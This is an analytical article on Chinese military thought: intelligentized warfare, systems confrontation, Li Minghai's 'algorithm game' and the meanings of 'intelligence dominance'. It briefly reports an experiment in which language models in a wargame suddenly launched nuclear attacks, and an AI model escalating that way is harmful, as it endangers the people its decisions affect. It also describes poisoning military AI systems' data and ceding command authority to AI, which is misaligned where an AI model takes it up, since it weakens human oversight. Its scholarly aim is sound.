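# Intelligence dominance and cognitive domain operations in Chinese military thought

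## The Academy of Military Science and the idea of intelligentized warfare

Intelligence dominance (制智权) and cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) are two concepts in the military theory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Intelligence dominance means control of the contest in intellect, both human and machine, and does not refer to espionage. Cognitive domain operations aim to change how an enemy's public, troops or leaders perceive, judge and decide. A related idea is systems confrontation, the view that whole networks of forces, sensors and command posts fight one another. Another is algorithmic competition, the contest to out-predict and out-plan the enemy with better algorithms. PLA writers connect all four ideas with intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), the form of war they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring about.

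Many of these ideas come from individual officers, some of them at institutions other than the Academy of Military Science (AMS), though readers abroad often credit them to AMS or to "the PLA". The leadership has endorsed only part of the vocabulary.

### The academy and the university

The AMS dates from 1958. Its first job was to develop a military "science" from Marxist theory, and its scholars later turned to the lessons of foreign armies. Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist on the PLA, reports in China Brief's *China's “New” Academy of Military Science* that its fundamental purpose is to write the internal guidelines, which Western armies call doctrine, for using forces at the tactical, operational and strategic levels. The academy also drafts China's defense white papers and publishes the journal *China Military Science*. It answers directly to the Central Military Commission (CMC),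 the body under Xi Jinping that commands the PLA.

Xi began a large reorganization of the PLA in late 2015. The first round set up joint commands and a Strategic Support Force, which older studies mention often. *A New Step in China's Military Reform* (Wuthnow, 2025) describes how Xi abolished that force in April 2024 and created an Information Support Force. The second round reached the AMS in 2017. Six research institutes moved into the academy from the PLA's former general departments. Most were technical, including those for systems engineering, chemical defense and defense technology. The CMC gave the presidency to Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun, an engineer who had run the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The academy's theorists stayed, in two new institutes, one for war and one for political work.

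Merging the institutes was meant to bring doctrine writers closer to the people developing technology. The academy's 2013 strategy textbook contained almost nothing about AI, robotics or big data. Wuthnow attributes this partly to the newness of the technologies and partly to organization, since doctrine writers had little contact with the PLA's engineers and even less with civilian ones. In early 2019, after the merger, he reported from conversations with AMS staff that scholars still worked largely in their own communities.

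In *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, Tang (2026) describes new Regulations on Military Theory Work, in force since March 1, 2026. The regulations create channels for troops to pass problems up to theorists, and procedures for testing what the theorists send back. Commentaries on the rules in *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, concede that operational experience still feeds only weakly into research, and name faults such as "self-directed agendas, shortsightedness, and exaggeration". Tang reads Xi's repeated calls for better theory since 2016 as a sign that earlier calls failed. That is a fair inference, and a reason not to assume that every new concept from PLA theorists is a plan the troops are about to carry out.

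The PLA's National Defense University (NDU), which is separate from the Academy of Military Science (AMS), is the PLA's highest school for officers and trains commanders from senior colonel upward. (Wuthnow works at the American university with the same English name.) The AMS and the NDU are easy to confuse because both have published a book called *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学). The AMS issued editions in 1987, 2001 and 2013. The NDU issued its own in 1999 and 2015, and revised the 2015 edition in 2017 and 2020. The title page of the 2013 AMS edition names the academy's Military Strategy Research Department as author. An NDU team under its deputy commandant, Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, wrote the 2020 text.

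Specialists also confuse the two books. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) cites the 2013 edition but calls it an NDU textbook. The mistake matters because the books treat AI differently. The 2013 book barely mentions it, whereas most of the 2020 book's chapters on the individual services list intelligentization as a requirement. Anyone who takes them for successive editions of one work will conclude that the AMS changed its mind, when the NDU wrote the 2020 book.

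### From mechanized to intelligentized war

PLA theorists divide the history of war into stages, each with its own form of war (战争形态). According to an essay in PLA Daily (2019), each form has three elements: the technology of the equipment, the organization of the forces and the way commanders use them. A leap in technology is the decisive change, and the other two follow from it. A new form exists only when all three have changed in succession, so by this test buying drones and software does not create one by itself. The forms so far are cold-weapon, firearm, mechanized and informatized war. On this account, recent conflicts are moving toward an advanced stage of informatized war with increasingly intelligent features.

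The scheme has Marxist roots, which PLA authors still cite. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an October essay on the development of military intelligentization, opens with Engels's remark that technical progress forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

Masafumi Iida's *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a 2022 survey for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, traces the later steps through Chinese texts. In mechanized warfare, a side wins through materials and energy, by physically destroying people and equipment. In informatized warfare (信息化战争), information becomes critical because it lets the services fight jointly, and cyberattacks and other non-physical means can paralyze the enemy's chain of command. In 2018, Li Shijiang and colleagues at the NDU defined the next step, intelligentized warfare, as a form of warfare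 "supported primarily by AI technologies and methods".

PLA authors expect command to change the most. Today's command systems collect and pass on information, and a human decides. In 2020, Xu Chunlei and colleagues described a system in which human and machine decide together through a "command brain". Unmanned systems would take over the fighting at the front, while people withdrew to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns. The battlefield would also extend into virtual space and the minds of leaders and commanders.

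There is debate over how much authority AI should have. In 2019, Yuan Yun and colleagues at the AMS proposed dividing authority between humans and AI by level of command. They argued that at the tactical level, humans react too slowly for air, missile or network defense, so AI systems should have command authority unless the action is politically sensitive, has a special objective or takes place in a complex environment. At the campaign level, commanders could hand over part of the planning and resource allocation. Humans should keep decisions on when to start and stop fighting, and on weapons capable of mass casualties, however good the technology becomes. The AMS staff made this argument in a newspaper, and the PLA has not published it as a rule.

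Chinese military writers disagree about whether intelligentized warfare is new. Li Shijiang's group compares AI with gunpowder and the steam engine, each of which made an older kind of army obsolete. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call intelligentized warfare "the highest form of informatized warfare", which would make it the last part of the present stage. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering argues that the new warfare must grow out of the old, because AI is a kind of information technology, but that it could still prove revolutionary, depending on how AI develops. Iida thinks that most of the debate would fit under this intermediate view.

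Intelligentization has no settled definition. Elsa Kania, an American analyst whose early studies of the subject Iida singles out as pioneering, remarked in 2021 that the term is difficult to define precisely and that PLA authors use it in varying and sometimes inconsistent ways. Wuthnow's explanation of the term includes nanotechnology, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons as well as AI. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021), a study by an American research organization, limits it to AI and autonomous weapon systems, and expects their wide adoption to bring a new revolution in military affairs. CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, from a research center at Georgetown University, calls the vagueness of PLA definitions purposeful, though such a motive is hard to establish from outside.

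### The OODA loop

PLA writers base much of their case for AI in command on speed, which they explain with an American model, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). Suppose a radar crew picks up an aircraft (observe). The crew works out whose it is and where it is heading (orient), chooses a missile battery to engage it (decide) and gives the order to fire (act). If the aircraft turns before the order goes out, the crew has to begin again. A side that completes the loop faster can keep its opponent reacting to situations that no longer exist.

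An essay in PLA Daily (2021) gives the length of the loop in successive wars: about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003, and close to real time in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. The figures are not directly comparable, since the last refers to drones that both find and strike the target, but they show why the idea appeals. The essay concludes that if the trend holds, a commander who relies on experience alone will be too slow.

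### "Command of" something

Chinese military writers use the pattern 制…权, literally the power to control whatever fills the gap, to form terms for what a side must control. Adding the character for air gives 制空权, command of the air, and adding the character for sea gives 制海权, command of the sea. Translators use "command", "control", "dominance" and "superiority" for the same two characters, so the connection between the terms is often lost in English.

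The informatized stage added 制信息权, information dominance. Cheng (2022), in testimony to a commission of the US Congress, defined it as the ability to control information and its flow at a particular time and place. The side that has it collects more information than the adversary, manages it faster and uses it more precisely. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PLA Reconceptualizes Control of the Air* discusses Chai, a *PLA Daily* author who applies the same limits of time and place to control of the air. Chai argues that absolute control is hard to achieve and unnecessary, and that control over key battlefields at important stages is more practical.

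The forms of dominance also depend on one another. In *The USA Thinks in Domains; the PRC Thinks in Dominances*, the blogger cdrsalamander quotes a PLA text on the "three dominances" of air, sea and information. The text argues that a force without air and sea dominance lacks the physical means to seize and hold information dominance.

The Chinese term for intelligence dominance puts 智 (intellect) in the same slot, which English readers can miss. In 2018 the state news agency Xinhua listed 制智为要, roughly "controlling intellect is what matters", among the core ideas of intelligent operations. The translation in China Brief's *A Smarter Battlefield* reads "system intelligence is central", which leaves out the verb 制 (control).

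### Which texts carry weight

Two kinds of document would settle most questions about what the PLA has adopted, and outsiders can see neither. One is the set of internal regulations that the AMS helps to write. The other is the CMC's military strategic guidelines, which function as China's military strategy. For what remains, Wuthnow and Fravel (2022), in *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'*, separate authoritative sources, which speak for the party or the PLA, from "authoritative but not definitive" ones, whose authors probably know the official position but do not set it. A rough ranking follows from that:

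| Text | Issued by | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Military strategic guidelines | CMC | The strategy itself, but the CMC does not publish the content |
| White papers, party documents, spokespersons' statements | Party and state | The official line, in broad terms |
| *Science of Military Strategy* | AMS or NDU, depending on the edition | What a leading institution thinks senior officers should learn |
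| *China Military Science* | AMS | What PLA theorists are working on |
| Signed essays in *PLA Daily* | Individual authors | What one author proposes and the army's newspaper will print |

A document can rank high and still be of limited use. White papers stand near the top, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Wood (2015), in *In a Fortnight*, judged that year's edition to be meant mainly for foreign readers. CSET researchers add that high-level plans are poor indicators of what happens in practice, so they also read officers' own writings.

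An essay in *PLA Daily* shows that its author holds a view. If other authors take the idea up over several years, it has some currency; "dissipative warfare", for example, appeared in the paper in 2023, 2025 and March 2026. No number of essays can show that the CMC has approved an idea or that any unit trains for it. An author's affiliation is also worth checking. *A Smarter Battlefield* presents Li Minghai, a prolific writer on intelligentized warfare, as an analyst from *PLA Daily*, whereas Iida places Li at the NDU.

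*Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) identifies a "decisive doctrinal turn" in the NDU's 2020 textbook that makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (Wuthnow, China Brief) compares the book with the 2017 revision, finds no fundamental rethinking, and classes it as teaching material, not doctrine as such. The book's wording favors Wuthnow's reading. It refers to the "intelligentized features of informationized local wars", so informatized war is still the category and AI is a growing part of it. The book does add the cognitive domain to the areas in which the services should operate together.

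### The official position

The idea of intelligentized warfare has entered higher-ranking texts slowly. The 2015 white paper called for the PLA to prepare for "informatized local wars". The 2019 white paper still described war as evolving toward informatized warfare, but added that intelligentized warfare "is on the horizon". The CMC adopted new strategic guidelines that year, but Wuthnow and Fravel compared the official terminology before and after and concluded that the guidelines largely relabeled the 2014 strategy. The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, called for the PLA to speed up mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together, so the leadership does not treat the earlier stages as finished. In December 2025, Puranen and Kukkola still gave "informatised warfare" as the form of war in the current guidelines, and noted that China had published no strategy for military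 AI.

Xi returned to the subject on July 30, 2026, two days before the PLA's anniversary, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. According to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the network information system, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". He also pressed the PLA to meet its goals for 2027, its centenary. He thus endorsed unmanned systems and AI as equipment, but Xinhua's report mentions neither intelligence dominance nor the cognitive domain.

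## Systems confrontation and algorithmic competition

Systems confrontation (体系对抗) predates the PLA's interest in AI and has firmer official backing than most terms used in intelligentized warfare. PLA authors were using the term widely by the mid-2000s, and PLA textbooks call it the basic mode of joint campaigns. In its 2015 white paper, the Chinese government tasked the PLA with winning "system-vs-system operations". Engstrom (2018) reconstructed the concept from PLA textbooks, articles and white papers in the RAND report *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare*.

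Systems confrontation is a fight between two *tixi* (体系). *Tixi* is one of two common Chinese words that English translates as "system". The other, *xitong* (系统), means a system that does a particular job, such as a radar network. A *tixi* joins several *xitong* into a larger whole. The same object can be either, depending on the viewpoint. A computer is a *tixi* to the person repairing its parts and a *xitong* to the person running an office network.

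### The operational system

PLA authors call the *tixi* that fights a campaign the operational system (作战体系). Some divide it into four parts and some into seven, but the functions are much the same, and most sources list five:

| Component | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Command | Commanders and staffs, command posts, the information systems they use |
| Firepower strike | Air, missile, space, sea and land forces that hit targets |
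| Information confrontation | Attack on enemy networks and defense of one's own |
| Reconnaissance intelligence | Sensors in space, in the air, at sea and on the ground |
| Support | Logistics, equipment repair, communications and navigation services |

Most of an operational system does not exist in peacetime. The PLA would assemble it for a particular campaign, such as a blockade or air-raid defense, and adjust it as the campaign went on. Information networks would connect its parts, so that a missile unit could fire at targets that another service's aircraft had found. Textbooks express the gain from connecting the parts as 1 + 1 > 2, but warn that serious damage to one subsystem can make the whole less effective than the sum of its parts.

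PLA theorists derived what they call system destruction warfare (体系破击战) from American wars. It aims to stop the enemy's operational system from functioning, after which, in theory, the enemy loses both the ability and the will to resist. In Kosovo in 1999, the US-led coalition paralyzed Yugoslavia's command and air defenses, and Belgrade gave in with much of its army intact. Iraq's army suffered far more in 1991, but PLA theorists concluded that its destruction had not been necessary to liberate Kuwait. A 2009 PLA textbook places system destruction warfare at the core of the unpublished strategic guidelines.

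### Removing a link

Engstrom ranks the flow of information first among the PLA's targets, especially the data links that serve the command system. A unit that loses these links becomes "information isolated" and no longer knows what to do with its weapons. Planners can also attack a capability such as reconnaissance, or the physical nodes of a whole network, though destroying the nodes takes many accurate strikes over a wide area. Another option is to disrupt the enemy's timing. If a strike destroys a launcher just before its orders arrive, the command post has to notice the loss, pick another launcher and begin the cycle again.

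Attacking links in a kill chain, the series of steps from noticing a target to hitting it, is appealing because the success rates of the steps multiply. One version of the chain, in a PLA Daily essay (2021), has four steps: find and identify, track, strike, and assess the result. If a hypothetical coastal force has forty missile launchers and each step succeeds nine times in ten, the whole chain succeeds about 66 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). An enemy would have to destroy twenty launchers to halve the force. If the enemy instead jams the link that carries tracking data, so that tracking succeeds only one time in ten, the chain succeeds about 7 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.07), even though all forty launchers and their crews are unharmed.

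The same arithmetic shows how a backup helps the defender. If the coastal force has a second tracking link that the jamming does not reach, and that link works nine times in ten, the chain's chance of working returns to about 66 percent. The method is therefore effective only where the enemy has no substitute for what it loses, and the attacker has to know this in advance. PLA textbooks accordingly tell planners to work out each target's "degree of influence" on the whole system and look for bottlenecks, which requires a great deal of intelligence about a foreign military's networks.

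### Rehearsals

The PLA has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so exercises are the nearest thing to evidence of how it operates in practice. *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts* (Burke, Gunness and colleagues, 2020), another RAND report, traces the PLA's attempt to turn system destruction into procedures, under the name "target-centric warfare". The PLA began this work in 2009 in the Jinan Military Region, then one of its regional commands.

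In an exercise called Vanguard-2011, staff tested software that turned reconnaissance reports into a list of targets. The program graded each target by the level of destruction required and the likely casualties, then helped commanders calculate which forces could do the job. The PLA apparently used it again in Penglai-2012, a joint exercise with a maritime scenario, where commanders sent the results directly to terminals at the firing units. After a final exercise later that year, the PLA added the findings to its training instructions. These accounts come from the PLA's own press, which reported the last exercise as a comprehensive success. They are good evidence that units rehearsed the method, but only weakly support the conclusion that it would work against an enemy using jamming, concealment and movement.

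Chinese writers differ on whether AI will make a force easier or harder to paralyze. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, civilian scholars in Beijing, argue in *The Influence of AI Technology on the Form of War* (2020) that AI encourages decentralized networks that rearrange themselves during a battle. They expect such networks to be more effective and more likely to survive. In a *PLA Daily* article of November 12, 2026, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng also recommend distributed networks, but they warn that connecting everything is dangerous. An enemy can "poison" the data on which AI models depend. If AI systems then act on one another's output without human review, one node's failure can spread until the whole system collapses.

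These arguments concern different kinds of failure. A decentralized network can route around a radar that a missile has destroyed, but a radar that keeps reporting nonexistent aircraft does more damage the better the network works, because every unit receives the false report.

An essay in War on the Rocks, an American defense magazine, concludes that military networks are so large, and AI will probably manage so much of them, that only AI will be able to analyze and attack them in real time. On this reading, the PLA's ultimate aim is to adapt its own system faster than the adversary can adapt its own, so the contest would depend heavily on whose software is better.

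### Li Minghai's algorithm game

Li Minghai, a senior colonel and deputy director of the NDU's center for responding to war and crises, wrote in *PLA Daily* in January 2019 that confrontation was moving from systems to an "algorithm game" (算法博弈), also translated as algorithmic competition. He wrote that superiority in algorithms would determine superiority in war. Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, connect the phrase with algorithmic game theory, an academic field that combines computer science, game theory and behavioral economics to study decisions among competing parties. Researchers had already discussed using it to plan border patrols and guard infrastructure.

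Li begins with the fog of war, the uncertainty in which commanders have to act. In passages that The Washington Times (2019) translated, he attributes this fog to data that nobody can process in time, and he expects large data sets and better algorithms to "disperse" it. He also expects quantum computing to speed up the processing exponentially. An essay in PLA Daily (2020) proposes putting much the same idea into practice by gathering data from sensors in every domain, pooling it in cloud and supercomputing systems, and building an advantage in data, computing power and algorithms.

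Li argues that better processing leads to better prediction. The side with superior algorithms can foresee how the battle will develop, so it can find the best way to fight and have new plans ready whenever the enemy does something different. A side that always has the best plan, and has it sooner, can achieve its aims before the fighting starts, which Li calls winning "before the war".

Processing can remove only the uncertainty that comes from unprocessed data. It does not reveal what no sensor has recorded or what an enemy commander has not yet decided. Quantum computers offer exponential speedups on some kinds of calculation, but nobody has shown that battle planning is one of them.

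A deeper problem with moving from prediction to a best plan is that an opponent with an equally good algorithm can anticipate the plan. For example, an attacker can land on a northern or a southern beach, and a defender has one reserve to place. The landing succeeds only where the reserve is absent. If the attacker's algorithm identifies the northern beach as best, the defender's algorithm will too, and the defender will put the reserve there. In game theory, the attacker's safest course is to choose at random, which succeeds half the time. More computing power cannot improve those odds against a defender who also chooses at random, but a drone that finds the reserve can. Sensors and data links therefore remain as important as before, and algorithmic competition is better understood as a contest within systems confrontation than as its successor.

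PLA usage is consistent with this. Nearly eight years after Li's article, Sheng and colleagues still treat the operational system as the thing AI will transform. Wuthnow's slides for the US National Defense University still list system destruction warfare as a core PLA concept, alongside the newer "multi-domain integrated joint operations".

### Prediction as a means of control

Two articles published by the Jamestown Foundation give different readings of Li. Brent Eastwood, writing in China Brief in February 2019, called the algorithm game a "curious notion" and grouped it with Li's other aspirations, including a "cloud brain" that would link combat units to an intelligent network and help them make decisions. Eastwood found that Li offered no concrete steps toward building the cloud brain, and thought such capabilities might be decades away. The criticism about missing steps has held up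 better than the estimate, which predates today's large language models.

Two months later, Wang and Dotson wrote that the PLA would want such foresight for "war control", which the AMS's 2013 strategy textbook describes as the ability to regulate the intensity and scope of a war precisely enough to achieve the state's political aims. The textbook sets four limits: a conflict must not grow until it threatens the state's survival, sets off simultaneous crises at home and abroad, fundamentally harms the economy or prevents China from reaching its development goals. Within those limits, PLA strategists seem willing to escalate deliberately.

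Control in this sense means that commanders direct their own forces and also narrow the enemy's choices by striking its weapons and information systems, so system destruction serves a political purpose. This control depends on predicting how the enemy will respond. Wang and Dotson considered such prediction beyond human ability and suggested that strategists like Li hope machines can do it. They knew of no official doctrine that contained Li's ideas, although his post and his publishers' standing suggested that such ideas were circulating among the people who work on doctrine.

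Wang and Dotson's reading explains why an officer at a crisis response center would care about algorithms, but it depends on harder predictions than battlefield planning does. A model can be trained to recognize a type of radar from thousands of recordings. There has never been a full-scale war between nuclear great powers to provide similar data on how their leaders respond to carefully measured escalation. A commander who trusts such a forecast may escalate further than one who knows it is a guess.

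### Doubts in the PLA's own press

*PLA Daily* has printed objections to nearly every step of Li's argument. A May 2020 essay warned that algorithms built on big data are fragile when an enemy feeds them bad data, and that such tampering is normal in war. Faster decisions also leave the other side less time to respond, which increases the temptation to strike first. A year later, another *PLA Daily* author praised intelligent sensors for giving commanders a clear view of the battlefield, but concluded that battles would become harder to predict because the situation changes so quickly.

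The best-qualified skeptics are two of Li's colleagues at the NDU, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. Hu, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), the two grant that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, would make fewer mistakes than people and reduce miscalculation. But they warn that it would also be opaque and unpredictable, and that nobody has experience of using it in war, so it could surround commanders with an ever thicker "artificial intelligence fog".

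Rong and Hu also cite other scholars' argument that precise predictions may make leaders overconfident and lead them to take desperate gambles. As a warning about machine judgment, they describe an experiment in which large language models playing a wargame suddenly launched nuclear attacks. Li expects uncertainty to shrink as the machines improve, but Rong and Hu, who are writing about a more powerful technology than the one Li described, expect the machines to become a source of uncertainty.

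Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng wrote in *PLA Daily* on November 24, 2026, that commanders in older wars had few enough variables to pick the best of several plans. In intelligentized war, they argued, there are more variables, and the best plan keeps changing as the two sides interact. They advised commanders to have AI quickly list the feasible plans, estimate the chances and costs of each, and choose the most adaptable, which they called a satisfactory solution.

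In a simple example, Plan A wins 70 percent of the time if the enemy stays put and 20 percent if the enemy moves, while Plan B wins 55 percent of the time in either case. A commander who is sure the enemy will stay should choose A, but one who thinks the odds are even should choose B, because A's average falls to 45 percent. Better algorithms still help by improving the estimate of the odds. Zhang and Meng keep much of Li's optimism and expect AI to detect an opponent's intentions early enough to give warning, but they drop the certainty that winning "before the war" depends on.

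Sheng and colleagues also differ from Li on timing. They expect operational systems to learn during the fighting through updated data and algorithms, so an advantage fixed in advance would not last long, and the side that improves faster would gain more the longer the war continues.

### Connecting the parts

Both systems confrontation and the algorithm game require units to share data almost instantly, which the PLA did not yet do in its operations when Burke and colleagues wrote in 2020. In exercises over the previous decade, staffs had struggled with the volume of information, and the PLA's culture was unused to the initiative that the concept demands of junior commanders. The targeting software also needed large amounts of accurate data about the enemy. In 2024, CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* collected further doubts from Chinese experts about the military use of AI. Since then,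 according to the translator of Rong and Hu's essay, PLA discussion has turned to practical matters such as procuring AI and deploying models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Some of China's likely opponents assume that the gap is closing. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, by Chang Chih-wei (張志威) in a Taiwanese naval journal, describes PLA wargaming as already reorganized around data and algorithmic competition, and names two AI decision systems that support it. Chang worries most that such systems can fill in the missing parts of an incomplete picture, which would undermine Taiwan's practice of hiding its forces to preserve them. Chang advises the navy to contaminate the PLA's data and use decoys, the kind of attack that Sheng and colleagues fear. A defense planner has reason to assume the worst, so the article is better evidence of how Taiwan's navy sees the threat than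 of how well the software performs.

Zhang Xicheng complained in *PLA Daily* on November 25, 2026 that some units have received new equipment but still plan from old experience and use intelligent platforms as if they were fighting a mechanized war. He wrote that even the most advanced piece of smart equipment is only a "technological ornament" (科技摆件) if data do not flow, the parts of the force remain separate and trained people are lacking. He wanted the army to train people who understand both algorithms and tactics, and to test its systems in realistic combat exercises instead of leaving them in laboratories and on display stands.

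## Intelligence dominance: what is to be controlled

If better algorithms win wars, a commander needs another kind of control besides control of the air, the sea and the flow of information. Some PLA authors call it 制智权 (*zhizhiquan*), "intelligence dominance" or, literally, "command of the intellect". The term is ambiguous only in English, because Chinese has a different word, 情报, for the intelligence that spies and reconnaissance units gather.

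Intelligence dominance concerns what a side can work out from information, whereas information dominance concerns collecting and moving it. Suppose two navies buy the same satellite pictures of a port. One uses software to compare them with years of earlier pictures and concludes that the ships there will probably sail within a day. The other relies on three analysts with a backlog, so it does not know that the ships are likely to sail. Intelligence dominance still requires a good share of information dominance, because the software has no new pictures to analyze if an enemy cuts the satellite link.

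Zhang Shuangxi, an AMS researcher, made a similar distinction between the two technologies in a *PLA Daily* interview in July 2026. Zhang said that early machines could only store and transmit weather data, which scientists then had to analyze by hand, whereas AI systems find patterns and make predictions themselves. Zhang describes this as a step from "fast transmission" to "autonomous cognition". Computers have calculated weather forecasts since the 1950s, so the example understates what early machines could do, but the distinction is still useful.

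### Who has used the term

Xinhua's article of March 1, 2018, put 制智为要 ("controlling intelligence is key") first in its list of six ideas for understanding intelligent operations. China Brief mistranslated 制 as "system" instead of "controlling", and may have done so because the character has that sense in 制度, the word for a system or institution.

Iida collected related expressions that later appeared in the military press. Eight days after the Xinhua article, Ren Zehua and Jing Bing wrote of "intelligence superiority" (智能优势), which they expected to bring advantages in decisions and actions. In February 2019, *China National Defense Daily* published an article by Dong Jianmin with a headline that Iida translates as "Future Wars Will Be Fought to Capture the Dominance of Intelligence". Its key term, *duozhiquan*, is closely related to 制智权 but not the same. That July, Liu Haimin and Guo Qiucheng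 predicted that the struggle for control would shift from information, sea and air to intelligence, space and networks.

The vocabulary was still unsettled in September 2019, when Xu Yan and Fu Wanjuan wrote an essay on forms of dominance. Iida reports that for "virtual spaces" they listed supremacy in the information, electromagnetic, cyber and psychological domains, but not intelligence. The full term 制智权 appears in a *PLA Daily* essay of February 11, 2020, by Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng.

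No named AMS author is confirmed to have used 制智权 (intelligence dominance). AMS staff have written on related subjects, including Yuan Yun and colleagues on which decisions AI may take over and Zhang Shuangxi on the technology. On this evidence, individual military writers use the term, and calling it an AMS concept is a mistake.

### A loop with no exit

Li and Zhao call intelligence dominance (制智权) the "key support" for winning an intelligentized war. They say it consists of advantages in data, computing power, algorithms and weapons control, each of which depends on the one before.

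The opening contest in intelligentized war is over who controls the data. Satellites, drones, underwater sensors and electronic listening equipment gather data from every domain, and software aligns the data to a common time and map. People now do most of the sorting and pattern recognition, but Li and Zhao want machines to do it with people assisting. They describe informatized war as having "humans in the loop" and intelligentized war as having "data in the loop".

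Supercomputers and cloud systems then connect the separate pieces, which might show that a radar track, a radio intercept and a photograph describe the same ship. Algorithms use the combined picture to draft plans. Li and Zhao expect these algorithms to find connections that logical reasoning would miss, and to grow from "naive" to "mature" by training on complex simulated contests. Finally, the control system loads routes and strike plans into the weapons before or during the operation, and the weapons use image recognition to correct their aim as they approach a target.

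The aim is to run the OODA loop so efficiently that the enemy never gets past the first two steps, observing and orienting. Li and Zhao write that the enemy's "OO" falls into a 死循环, the term Chinese programmers use for an infinite loop, in which code keeps repeating because its exit condition is never met.

In a hypothetical case, a defender needs ten minutes to find an attacking force and work out what it is doing, but the attacker changes position and formation every six minutes. The defender's picture is out of date before anyone can act on it, so the staff has to start again. If better software cuts the ten minutes to four, the defender has two minutes left to decide and fire. The trap depends on the relative speed of the two sides, and the slower side can escape it with a moderate improvement.

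A defender can also act without an accurate picture, by firing at fixed targets such as ports and airfields or by giving its units standing orders for when they lose contact. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng recommended a similar approach for intelligentized forces in November 2026. In their design, soldiers, drones and command centers all observe and judge for themselves and share the results, so that a basic loop continues even after the enemy hits a command post. Li and Zhao do not discuss an enemy organized this way, which would be much harder to freeze.

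### From computing to coercion

A second reading pairs intelligence dominance with 制脑权, control of the brain. *New Tech, New Concepts*, a 2022 article by Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, argues that the core of intelligentized warfare is using AI to directly control the will of presidents, legislators, commanders and citizens. The article's parallel Japanese and English texts differ slightly in how they relate the two terms. The English says that "intelligence dominance" or "control of the brain" will become new areas of struggle, as if these were two names for one thing. The Japanese joins the terms with や, a particle that lists separate examples.

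Takagi's main illustration comes from a book by Pang Hongliang, a Chinese strategist who proposed the concept of intelligentized warfare as early as 2004. In Pang's scenario, a tiny unmanned device, perhaps disguised as a small animal, enters the rooms of a country's top decision-makers. At the right moment, it threatens the target or the target's family with lethal or non-lethal weapons, drugs or some future form of mind control. It projects text, voice or images to convey the attacker's demands. Because the public would be furious if it found out, the attacker also spreads fake news to discredit the government and prepare citizens to accept the change of policy.

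Takagi says this is not an official Chinese plan and warns against mistaking officers' books for policy. Takagi's example is *Unrestricted Warfare* (1999), by two Chinese air force colonels, which was published in English with the subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America* although China never adopted it as strategy. Takagi treats Pang's theory differently, arguing that Xi officially adopted it in 2019. That year's white paper does not fully support this claim. It said intelligentized warfare was on the horizon, which endorses Pang's forecast of a new form of war but none of Pang's methods.

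Some cases would count as intelligence dominance on only one of these readings. A president may receive accurate reports, understand them perfectly and still give in because a device has threatened the family. This counts as control of the brain, but the technical reading does not cover it because the president observed and oriented without error. Conversely, in a battle between two fleets of unmanned boats, one side's software may plan faster and win before any human on the losing side has formed an opinion. Li and Zhao would recognize this as the result they want, although it does not involve controlling anyone's brain.

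Deception fits both readings, which helps to explain why they are hard to separate. If false data lead the enemy's software to recommend the wrong move and the enemy commander follows the advice, the attacker has defeated the software and misled the commander. Which reading a capability fits can also depend on how a side uses it. Zhang and Meng expect AI to extract an opposing commander's personal style from large volumes of intercepted communications. Using this profile to predict the commander's next order stays within the technical reading, but using it to choose the threat the commander will fear most moves toward Pang's reading.

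PLA writers move between the two ideas. In February 2019, Dong Jianmin argued that human brains and senses could not process large amounts of fast-changing information, so commanders needed intelligent systems to help them decide. Four months later, according to Iida, Dong wrote about controlling the enemy's thoughts and consciousness, but called that goal "cognitive supremacy". The *PLA Daily* essay of May 2021 puts both ideas under one subheading, 夺智攻心, "seize the intellect, attack the mind". The technical reading of 制智权 has better support, because Li and Zhao use the exact term, and none of the parts they set out involves fear or persuasion.

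### Faster than a commander can think

The case for seeking intelligence dominance rests largely on speed. Going by the *PLA Daily* figures, an OODA cycle shrank by a factor of 432 between the Gulf War of 1991 and the Iraq War of 2003. Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu, who give these figures, conclude that windows of advantage now open and close too quickly for a side to use them without preparation.

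As machines speed up the other steps, the human decision becomes the slowest one. Suppose a commander deliberates for two minutes of a ten-minute cycle and the other steps take eight. If AI cuts those eight minutes to ten seconds, deliberation takes up 120 of the remaining 130 seconds, or 92 percent of the cycle. Any further large gain in speed has to come from shortening or removing the human decision.

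Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, found that some PLA thinkers expected this to end in a battlefield "singularity" (奇点), the point at which human minds can no longer keep pace with combat. Humans would then move from being "in the loop", taking part in each decision, to being "on the loop", supervising and keeping ultimate authority. A defense industry expert whom Kania cites foresaw an "OODA 3.0" in which AI drives the cycle.

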